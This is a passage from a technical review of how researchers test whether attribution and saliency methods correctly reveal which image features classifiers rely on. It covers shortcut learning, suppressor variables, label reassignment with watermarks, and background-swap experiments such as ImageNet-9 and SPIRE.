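Here, I is the image, f is the classifier, and do(C = 1) means the experimenter sets the concept C to "present", whatever it would otherwise have been.

Goyal and colleagues trained networks to classify images of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, the colours are evenly split within each class. In the other, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green, so a network that used only colour would be right 90% of the time. The researchers recoloured each test bar and compared the outputs. With enough training data, recolouring had no effect for either dataset, because the networks had learned to use only orientation, which always matches the class.

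TCAV gave colour a score of zero for the balanced dataset but 1.0, the highest possible, for the biased one. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class made the second score misleading. TCAV's scoring method may also have contributed, because it counts how often a step raises the class score, not by how much. A tiny effect that always raised the class score would therefore get 1.0.

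TCAV failed because the tester measured the colour's effect directly, but it would have passed if the tester had assumed that a 90% reliable colour must be important.

### Setting correlations and measuring effects

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They control the correlation between feature and label, then measure the effect in every trained model. Large multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. The tool under test, visual concept ranking, builds on TCAV. A separate model that matches images with words rates how well each of thousands of English words fits each picture. The tool then finds a direction in the multimodal model's internal activity for each word and calculates how much a step in that direction changes the probability of a particular answer.

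Janizek and colleagues validated the tool on simple drawings before applying it to photographs of skin lesions. The drawings vary in eight pairs of features:

- red or green
- left or right
- top or bottom
- one shape or many
- horizontal or vertical
- square or circle
- empty or filled
- striped or solid

Each training set has 400 drawings, half with the label "positive" and half "negative". The correlation between one feature of the pair and the label "positive" is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the other feature has the opposite correlation. At 0.5, a feature should appear in 75% of the positive drawings and 25% of the negative ones. (The formula printed for the negative drawings gives half as many, which is probably a slip, since the percentages given for a later experiment follow the simple rule.)

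They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B ten times at each setting, on resampled versions of the training set, to complete the sentence "This image is" with one of the two labels. This produced 400 models with two features each, or 800 comparisons. They measured each feature's effect on 200 new drawings, 50 for each combination of the two features being present or absent. The effect is the average probability of "positive" with the feature minus the average without it. Because the combinations are balanced, the other feature cannot distort the result.

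Across the 800 comparisons, the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for each of six pairs, but there was no significant positive correlation for left/right or top/bottom. The tool therefore failed on position, which a saliency map shows well.

The figure of 0.53 may overstate how well the tool grades importance. For two of the pairs, the words Janizek and colleagues expected to matter did not, so they switched to words from the top of the tool's own list, such as "loops" for empty shapes and "spots" for filled ones. Choosing words after seeing the results makes agreement more likely. The effects also run from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a tool could do well by getting the sign right, even if it could not tell a strong effect from a moderate one. Reporting the correlation among the positive effects separately would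 better test graded importance.

A further experiment separates what a model learned from what happens to be true of the test pictures. In training, one feature of each pair predicted the label perfectly, while the other appeared in 10% of the positive drawings and 90% of the negative ones. The test pictures reversed the second feature's association with the label, so that it appeared in 80% of the positive drawings and 20% of the negative ones. Visual concept ranking gave this feature the correct negative sign in 92% of 60 cases. A simpler method, which only correlates how well the words fit the pictures with the model's outputs, did so in 18%. Without the reversal, the simpler method had tracked the measured effects slightly better than visual concept ranking.

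Janizek and colleagues counted a negative score for the second feature as correct because of how often that feature appeared with each label in training. But the first feature predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have ignored the second one, just as the network with the coloured bars ignored colour. A strongly negative score for such a model would be a false positive attribution, but it would still be counted as correct. Janizek and colleagues also correlated the scores with the measured effects, which avoids this problem.

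### Easy features can beat predictive ones

The bars show that a network can ignore a fairly reliable feature when a more reliable one is present. A network can also rely on a less reliable feature because it is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it.

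Their main experiments use lists of numbers instead of images. Each input mixes two hidden features, and its label is "plus" or "minus". The core feature indicates the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature at most 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiply its contribution to the input, which makes it stronger without changing how often it is right. Since the two features are correlated, even the statistically best classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. So they measure how much a network relies on the shortcut compared with the core feature, and subtract the same quantity for the best classifier. The difference, which they call the shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the network relies on the two features as the best classifier would.

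When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. They could still rely more on the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core feature, if it was strong enough. For example, this happened with a shortcut that was correct 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. The bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity was enough to produce it.

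Hermann and colleagues also derive a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity. Let a₁ and a₂ be the strengths of the two features. Let μ₁ and μ₂ express their predictivity as distances between the classes, so that μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

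$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

Under this condition, a feature that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as strong. A feature that is right only 60% of the time has to be about five times as strong as the 90% feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, so these thresholds will not hold exactly for an image classifier, but they show how a modest difference in strength could outweigh a difference in predictivity.

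One measure of a feature's strength in an image is the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, with the colour of each shape showing the value of its feature. They then trained ResNet-18s, smaller versions of BAM's networks, from random weights. When both shapes were equally predictive, the networks became more biased towards the circle as its area increased, up to five times the original. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the networks were biased towards it even if it was less predictive.

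They found the same thing with Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% while varying the background, then tested the networks on pictures where the two disagree, such as a waterbird on land. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on these pictures fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. These changes left the background's association with the label the same, so they altered the networks' reliance on it only through availability.

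Availability can therefore be a third way to grade importance, with the labels and frequencies held fixed. Hermann and colleagues compared saliency maps for two networks, one trained on images where the bird took up 40% of the area and one on images where it took up 80%. In the examples they show, the maps from four attribution methods moved from the background to the bird. Averages can mislead a tester who grades importance by size, because if a dog's total importance stays the same while its area quadruples, its average importance per pixel falls to a quarter.

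### What availability does to a ranking

Because features differ in availability, counting how often each one matches the label is not enough to rank two different features in a picture by importance. A caption that always matches the label may matter less than the photograph of a cab above it, and a background that matches 90% of the time may matter more than a small bird that matches 99% of the time.

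Rankings of one feature across several networks are safer. The dogs shown to BAM's ten scene classifiers all come from the same source, and if they have the same range of sizes at every k, differences in size cannot produce or reverse the ranking. A similar series should keep the feature's size, contrast and colour the same throughout. Availability may still vary somewhat. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a 2026 paper on linear and other networks, reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. If this also applies to BAM, it should strengthen the ranking, since the dog would be most available where it is most informative.

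A feature's importance also depends on the kind of network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a 2025 paper on activation functions, describes an experiment with images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where both halves predict the label. Changing only the activation function could make the network rely on either half.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) set predictivity and availability separately in non-image data. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Random errors make a feature less predictive, and a longer string makes it harder to learn. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy features better than plain multilayer networks did but handled long ones worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training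 settings, so the architecture may not account for all of the difference. Still, the ranking of a noisy but easy feature against a clean but difficult one could reverse between a transformer and a plain network trained on the same data.

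## When the data do not settle what the model uses

Most rankings of feature importance are inferred from the training data, on the assumption that the better a feature predicts the label, the more the network relies on it. This assumption fails when a network ignores a predictive feature because another feature predicts the label equally well, or when it relies on a feature that has no statistical connection with the label.

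### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attribution methods can reveal that a classifier depends on the background. They moved the birds from 5,000 photographs onto sky backgrounds and the dogs from another 5,000 onto bamboo forest backgrounds, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs.

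To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97% of the time, as often as it was right with the animals present. This is a keep-only test, which deletes everything except one feature and measures the remaining accuracy. On this basis, their ideal saliency map puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal.

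But the test shows only that the background is enough for the network, not that the network makes no use of the animal. To see the difference, let b be +1 for sky and −1 for bamboo, let o be +1 for a bird and −1 for a dog, and let either be 0 when that part of the picture is missing. A model answers "bird" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here are four models it could have learned:

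| Model's score | Background alone | Animal alone | Both, as in training | Bird in bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | right | guesses | right | "dog" |
| 2b + o | right | right | right | "dog" |
| b + 2o | right | right | right | "bird" |
| o | guesses | right | right | "bird" |

All four are always right on the training pictures, and a background test rules out only the last.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the animals and found that a model trained on these pictures can score high on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together, like the models in the middle two rows. For such a model, a map that divides the importance between animal and background could be correct but would score as wrong against Adebayo and colleagues' ideal map. This shows that the data and the background test don't settle whether the original network used the animals. It doesn't prove that the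 network did, since two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

Zhou and colleagues also object that if a saliency map is blank exactly where the dog is, the edge of the blank area has the shape of a dog. The network might be using that outline, so even a map that matches the ideal doesn't show that the animal is unimportant.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with the ideal map using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and was almost 0 for random maps. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.075. They then made a second target by weighting the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without an animal. VarGrad's score rose to 0.98, the highest of any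 method. A method scores well on this target mostly by mapping the background in the same way with and without the animal. An edge filter would largely do that too, since it highlights the same bamboo stems in both pictures whatever the network uses.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions and saliency maps, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether it was ready for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that had learned to use backgrounds and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a later paper from Adebayo, notes that explanations have often exposed misleading cues that people already suspected, but seem less effective at exposing unexpected ones.

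### The same objection to BAM

Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to BAM's graded datasets, because a network could identify every scene from the scenery and ignore the dogs at every k. But Yang and Kim check for this by removing the dogs and measuring the drop in accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this test but say that it uses pictures unlike the training data, so a drop might come from unfamiliarity.

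This worry seems minor for BAM. At k = 0.1, nine-tenths of the training pictures have no dog, and that share falls as k rises. Unfamiliarity with dog-free pictures should therefore cause the largest drops at high k, where Yang and Kim expect the smallest, so it would tend to hide their ranking.

The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between the object classifier f_o and the scene classifier f_s, because a model can't infer the scene from the object, or the object from the scene, in those pictures.

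### Using a feature that predicts nothing

A network can also rely on a feature that is useless for predicting the label by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a linear example, which becomes very simple if all its coefficients are 1. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let ρ be random noise that has nothing to do with y. The model receives two features:

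$$x_1 = y + \rho, \qquad x_2 = \rho$$

For instance, x₁ could be the brightness of an object, which depends on its class and on the lighting, and x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, which depends only on the lighting. The wall doesn't help anyone guess the class, but subtracting it removes the effect of the lighting:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (y + \rho) - \rho = y$$

If ρ has a standard normal distribution, the best model that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, a model that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time, and a model that computes x₁ − x₂ is always right. Shuffling x₂ among the examples lowers the accuracy of this last model from 100% to 76%. The model therefore relies on x₂, even though x₂ is statistically independent of the label.

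A suppressor can have the largest weight in the model. If the wall reflects only half the variation in lighting, so that x₂ = ½ρ, the best model is x₁ − 2x₂.

Wilming and colleagues also give a medical example in which a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influences the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

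To prevent this mistake, they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this rule, x₂ is unimportant and an attribution method should give it zero. One measure that does so is the activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. It is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, whereas the model's weights are 1 and −1.

Zero is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know which features are associated with the disease, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know what the model relies on, because the output changes by one whenever x₂ does. A benchmark based on association with the label therefore penalises methods that report reliance correctly. *Null importance* would call x₂ conditionally relevant but not marginally relevant, since it adds information only when x₁ is available.

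The argument for BAM also has a gap, because the scenery could act as a suppressor. Even if the scene class is independent of the object class, the scenery could help f_o correct for the lighting on the dog. BAM avoids this because the dog comes from a different photograph, so the new background carries no information about the light that fell on it. If an editor tinted each dog to match its new surroundings, f_o could use the scenery to undo the tint.

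### Attribution methods and suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods on images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class changes the brightness of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, changes the brightness of the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Random noise also affects every pixel.

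They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were nearly perfect. Averaged over many images, the maps from the gradient, LIME, SHAP and several other methods gave significant importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance gave that corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal has no distractor on top of it. Activation patterns and a few related methods did best at highlighting only the pixels associated with the class.

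*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows algebraically that, in a two-feature problem of this kind, several methods give the suppressor non-zero importance when the features are correlated. The activation pattern gives it zero importance, as does a version of the Shapley value based on how much of the label's variation the features explain. Both use the distribution of the data. A method that examines only the model cannot distinguish a suppressor from any other feature with a non-zero weight.

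Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from *Tetris*. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
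- In the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and each is either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Each task has three kinds of background: independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape show roughly what the background under it would have looked like and can therefore act as suppressors.

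Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model. One of their scores is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the shapes. The methods usually scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, and no method was best overall. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the model beat nearly all of them on the moving shapes and on XOR. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shapes task because the shapes stood out very clearly.

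They describe importance outside the shapes as false positives. But a network that uses the surrounding pixels to subtract the noise does rely on them, so some of this importance may correctly describe the network. A tester could find out how much by changing the pixels around a shape and measuring the effect on the network's output.

The XOR task also shows a problem with defining importance by association with the label. A light T and a light L are each equally common in both classes, so neither shape's brightness predicts the class by itself. If importance is judged one pixel at a time, no pixel is important. Clark and colleagues also accept features connected to the class by construction, so the shapes still count as important.

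*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for people who want suppressors left out of explanations. It starts from a local linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and converts the weights into something like an activation pattern. PatternLocal outperformed other methods on the tetromino images. It is better for answering the doctor's question, but not necessarily for finding out what the network uses.

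### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues deal with redundant features by making the original content of the images a poor guide to the label. Their procedure, in the version with two classes, has three steps:

1. Keep each image's true label with probability r and switch it to the other class otherwise.
2. Add a manipulation, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. Leave the others alone.
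3. Train a network on the new labels, and measure its accuracy on test images that have gone through the same process.

Suppose that the images show two species of bird. Even a network that identifies the species perfectly cannot tell which labels have switched. If it answers with the true species, it is right with probability r, and if it always answers with the opposite, it is right with probability 1 − r. Without the watermark, its expected accuracy is therefore at most

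$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

A network that ignores the watermark can reach at most 80% accuracy when r = 0.8, and 50%, the same as guessing, when r = 0.5. A network that uses the watermark can reach 100% in both cases. Any network whose true accuracy is above the limit for its value of r must therefore be using the watermark.

On a finite test set, a network might exceed the ceiling by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the probability of this with the binomial distribution. They have 100 test images per species, or 200 for a pair. At r = 0.5, a network that doesn't use the watermark gets each test label right with probability one half, and the probability that it gets at least 190 right, an accuracy of 95%, is

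$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-44}$$

At r = 0.8 the probability is still only about one in a billion. But a test accuracy of 55% would be weak evidence that the network uses the watermark, because at r = 0.5 a network that ignores it has about a 9% chance of getting 110 or more right.

The same method works with more than two classes and with several manipulations. Each true class then has some probability of receiving each new label, and the ceiling is the highest of these probabilities.

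### The joint effective region

The effective region of a manipulation is the set of pixels that it changes. Zhou and colleagues explain why it is wrong to expect a correct saliency map to highlight the watermark's effective region in images with a watermark and something else in images without one.

Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever the watermark is missing there. For a negative image, the correct map would then highlight the empty top edge, and a tester who expected the bottom edge would count this as a mistake.

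They therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible manipulations could change. In this example, it includes both edges for every image. With a single watermark, it is the area where the watermark would appear, even in images without one. If the watermark's position varies within a rectangle, it includes the whole rectangle. Clark and colleagues do the same in their linear and multiplicative tasks, where they count the places for both the T and the L as important, because the absence of one is as informative as the presence of the other.

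The score is the share of a map's total absolute importance that lies in the joint effective region. At r = 0.5, Zhou and colleagues expect a score close to 100% for a nearly perfect network, because nothing outside the region is associated with the label.

Suppressors complicate this expectation. One of the manipulations darkens the centre of the image, but the centre could also be dark because the photograph was taken at dusk. The edges are outside the manipulated region and carry no information about the label by themselves, but the network could use them to distinguish these cases, so a correct map might give them some importance. A watermark is much less prone to this problem, because a network can recognise text without comparing it with the rest of the picture.

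### How much importance the watermark should get

When r is above 0.5, the bird also carries information about the new label, so the network may use both the bird and the watermark. Zhou and colleagues say there is no standard way to divide the importance between them, but they calculate a range from the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds, averaged over the two orders in which the features could become available.

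Assume that a perfect network with r = 0.8 can reach the full 80% accuracy using the bird alone. With neither feature, its accuracy is 50%.

- If the watermark comes first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5. If it comes second, it raises it from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.2. The average is 0.35.
- If the bird comes first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3. If it comes second, accuracy is already 100% and it adds nothing. The average is 0.15.

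The watermark's share is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. If the species are so similar that the network gets less than 80% from the bird, the watermark's share is larger. In general, for a perfect network,

$$\text{watermark's share} \ge 1.5 - r$$

The bound is 1 at r = 0.5 and falls to 0.5 at r = 1, where every label is true.

The case of r = 1 shows that this number isn't a pure measure of reliance. The bird and the watermark then both predict the label perfectly, as the animals and backgrounds do in the bird and dog pictures. A network could use only the bird, yet the formula would still give the watermark half the credit. This is because Zhou and colleagues define accuracy with only the watermark available as the accuracy that remains when the network cannot distinguish images with the same watermark status. All such images have the same label, so confusing them doesn't lower accuracy, even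 if the network ignores the watermark. They call this result somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. So at r = 0.8, high accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but the figure of 70% depends on accepting their version of the Shapley value.

### Results on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues chose four pairs of species that a network often confuses and collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr. They used five manipulations that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident: blurring the outer part of the image, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and adding a watermark that resembles a camera's file name.

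They trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation, and scored saliency maps only for the roughly 70% of networks with a test accuracy above 95%. The five attribution methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

No method consistently put nearly all the importance in the joint effective region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would put about 40% there. LIME did worst, at 49%, probably because it divides the image into patches that don't match the manipulated area.

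| Maps | Share of image in the region | Share of importance in the region |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all manipulations | 40% | 69% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% |
| SHAP, blurring | 36% | 47% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% |
| All five methods, blurring | 36% | 45% |

Testing SHAP only on watermarks would have made it look much more reliable than it was on blurring. The methods also did slightly better when the manipulation was present (59% of the importance in the region) than when it was absent (56%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark to see what happens, but cannot easily add one.

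They also checked whether the maps track changes in reliance. As a network's accuracy rises during training at r = 0.5, it must be relying more on the manipulation. SHAP's maps of watermarks showed this increase clearly, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and manipulation.

Another experiment varied how visible the manipulation was while keeping its region the same size, for example by changing the watermark's font. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, even though the network needed small ones just as much. The other combinations showed no consistent trend. The SHAP result is worrying because people most need help finding artefacts they would otherwise miss.

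They also trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1.0, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. As r rises, the bird becomes a better clue, so the importance of the manipulation should be able to fall. SHAP's maps clearly showed this fall for watermarks. The gradient stayed near the expected range for watermarks, but only in images that had one. Other manipulations showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

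These results are poor, even with some allowance for suppressors. The edges of a picture might help a network judge a darkened centre, but that cannot easily explain why the five methods put an average of only 56% of the importance in the watermark's region. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain a real model, by training networks that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

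### The cost of random labels

The guarantee is strongest at r = 0.5, where the task is least natural. The network is trained on thousands of bird images, but only the watermark predicts the label. A network trained on true labels has to combine many clues, such as beak shape and wing colour, and an attribution method might do better or worse on that network than on a watermark detector. Raising r makes the task more natural, but the expected share of importance then becomes a range that depends on the Shapley value.

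The manipulations are also artefacts, not the kinds of objects people usually want to know about. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to insert more realistic features.

Pasting in objects would be simpler. A tester could take two of BAM's scene classes, assign the labels at random, and paste a dog into every picture with the label "bamboo forest". High test accuracy would then guarantee that the network uses the dog. But if the dog could appear anywhere, as in BAM, the joint effective region would cover the whole picture and every saliency map would score 100%. The tester would have to keep the dogs within one part of the picture, such as the lower left quarter, where a random map would score 25%.

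## Editing photographs to add, remove or replace objects and scenes

Label reassignment can guarantee that a network relies on a watermark, but it requires training a new network on partly random labels. Researchers can instead edit ordinary photographs to find out what an existing network relies on in them.

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an image and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, it might remove a dog from a photograph of a bedroom without altering the bed, the wallpaper or the light.

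One use of edited photographs is to build training data with a chosen correlation. If most of the dogs in a collection are in bedrooms, a researcher can remove dogs from some bedroom pictures and add them to other scenes until a dog no longer helps to predict the scene. As with BAM's composites, this determines which features help to predict the label, but the network might still learn to rely on others.

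The other use is to probe a finished model. The tester gives the network f the original image x and the edited image x′, and compares its scores for a class c:

$$\Delta = f(x)_c - f(x')_c$$

This measures the network directly, so it doesn't rely on an argument about what training tends to produce. But Δ includes the effect of everything the edit changed, and most edits change more than their target.

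A smudge left by editing does little harm in training pictures if it is equally common in every class, like the borders in BAM's main dataset, but a smudge in a probe distorts Δ whenever the network responds to it.

### What else each edit changes

The crudest edit covers the object with a grey or black box. As in deletion tests, the result is an unfamiliar picture. The box also covers some of the background, and its size still shows how large the object was. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much the box reveals by training a network on objects against plain black and testing it on photographs with the object covered. The network was right about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. It had never seen a natural background in training, so it was probably using the size of the box.

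Pasting adds an object from another photograph, and swapping the background puts the original object on a different photograph. The results have the same faults as BAM's composites, such as visible borders and mismatched lighting.

Inpainting removes an object and fills the gap with invented background, usually generated by a program trained on other photographs. The result can look natural, but the program may put back what the tester wanted to remove. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs because one might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Instead, they tiled the gap with a strip of the picture's own background. Bersch, Tran and Roig report in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) that automatic inpainting often repeated textures, created implausible structures or left part of the object behind. They therefore selected the region by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary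 and kept only the backgrounds that passed inspection.

A diffusion model generates an image from noise in many small steps, and it can follow a text instruction or a reference picture. It can make edits that cutting and pasting can't, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. But it usually regenerates the whole picture, so colours and details far from the target may shift slightly. A tester can copy the original pixels back outside a chosen region, but this may leave a seam, and it also restores any shadow that a removed object cast there.

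More realistic edits aren't always better for probing a network, because a diffusion model may change details that nobody notices but the network responds to. When the edit is a grey box, anyone can see what changed.

### Objects and backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues used several of these edits to compare how much image classifiers rely on the object and on the background. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures in each. They made seven edited versions of it. Three keep only the background, one keeps only the object, and three put the object on a new background. The new background comes from the same class in one version, a random class in another, and the next class on the list in the third.

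Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right on roughly 40–50% of test pictures, including the original photographs. So backgrounds carry a lot of information about the class, but this doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses it. To measure that, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on matched backgrounds (from the object's own class) with accuracy on random ones. They call the difference the background gap. These are their results for two ResNet-50s:

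| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a matched background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but by this measure the one trained on nine classes relies on the background more than twice as much. A tester who compared only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would miss this difference, because both networks lose about 20 points. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, 13.9 of those points are already lost when the object is pasted onto a matched background. That part of the loss must come from the cutting and pasting or from losing details of the original background, because a matched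 background doesn't suggest the wrong class. The matched pictures have the same kinds of artefacts as the random ones, so comparing the two removes most of the artefacts' effect.

Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of the test pictures require their background, because an ordinary network classified the original correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. This figure is probably too high, since it includes failures caused by roughly cut-out objects or misleading new backgrounds.

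Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on the images with random backgrounds. It was right only about 15% of the time when shown backgrounds alone. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the originals. These two networks could be used to test attribution methods, since the object should influence the one trained on random backgrounds more. The saliency maps that Xiao and colleagues show for two pictures agree with this ranking, but they don't score the maps.

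### Background reliance in later models

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller background gaps. But later models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. For six representative models, placing the object on a plain background lowered accuracy by about 12–16 percentage points. Given only the background, these six identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from 1,000 classes.

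Bersch and colleagues also made nearly a million composites to test how accuracy changes as the background becomes less suitable. They measured the distance between the object's class and the background's original class by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the two. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by about 9–19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant.

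They checked whether artefacts could explain this. Averaged over the models, the fall was 14.5 points, and it was still 9.9 points after they allowed for the size and position of the object and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out. On a separate sample, allowing for contrast at the pasted border made almost no difference. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a visual mismatch between a particular object and scene. The pattern also depends on the measure of distance, since distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, gave a different curve.

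One finding could complicate the scoring of interpretability tools. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches before combining them into one answer. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. A tool that reads the patches would highlight that object, even though the object did not determine the answer.

Averages can also hide large differences between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. On one class, one version lost 80% of its accuracy and another lost 20%. Most classes varied less between versions, which suggests that reliance on the background depends largely on the class and the data.

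The training objective seems to matter too. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders that have the same design and training data but different objectives. The encoders did about equally well on a standard accuracy test, but the paper's method lost the least accuracy when the ImageNet-9 backgrounds changed.

### Tennis rackets and the people who hold them

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used edits both to probe a network and to retrain it, in a procedure they call SPIRE. They first trained a ResNet-18 to list the objects in COCO photographs. To measure how much it relied on a second object to detect a first, they covered the second with a grey box in pictures that contained both, taking care not to cover the first, and counted how often the network's answer about the first changed. Covering the people in pictures of tennis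 rackets changed the answer about the racket 63% of the time.

Some of these changes may be reactions to the grey boxes. But in unedited photographs, the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and only 41.2% when they were not, which also suggests that it relied on people. Rackets without players may be smaller or partly hidden, but since the two results have different weaknesses, together they make a strong case that the network relied on people.

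Plumb and colleagues also show a picture in which the network no longer detected a racket after they removed a person. The saliency map for the original picture could lead someone to conclude that the network wasn't using the person.

Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which the answer changed at least 40% of the time. Counting how often objects appear together would not have found all of these. For example, people are in 54% of the pictures overall and in 54% of those with toothbrushes, but the network still relied on people to detect toothbrushes. In smaller datasets where the researchers controlled the correlation, 5 of 13 pairs showed little sign of reliance even when the two objects almost always appeared together.

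They then edited the training data to reduce the network's reliance. Suppose there are 200 pictures, of which 90 have a racket and a person, 10 have only a racket, 10 have only a person and 90 have neither. Covering people in some of the pictures with both would weaken the correlation. But every grey box would then appear alongside a racket, so the network could learn to use the boxes as a clue. SPIRE avoids this by adding four sets of 40 edited pictures:

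- From pictures with both, it covers the person in one set and the racket in another.
- From pictures with neither, it pastes a racket into one set and a person into another.

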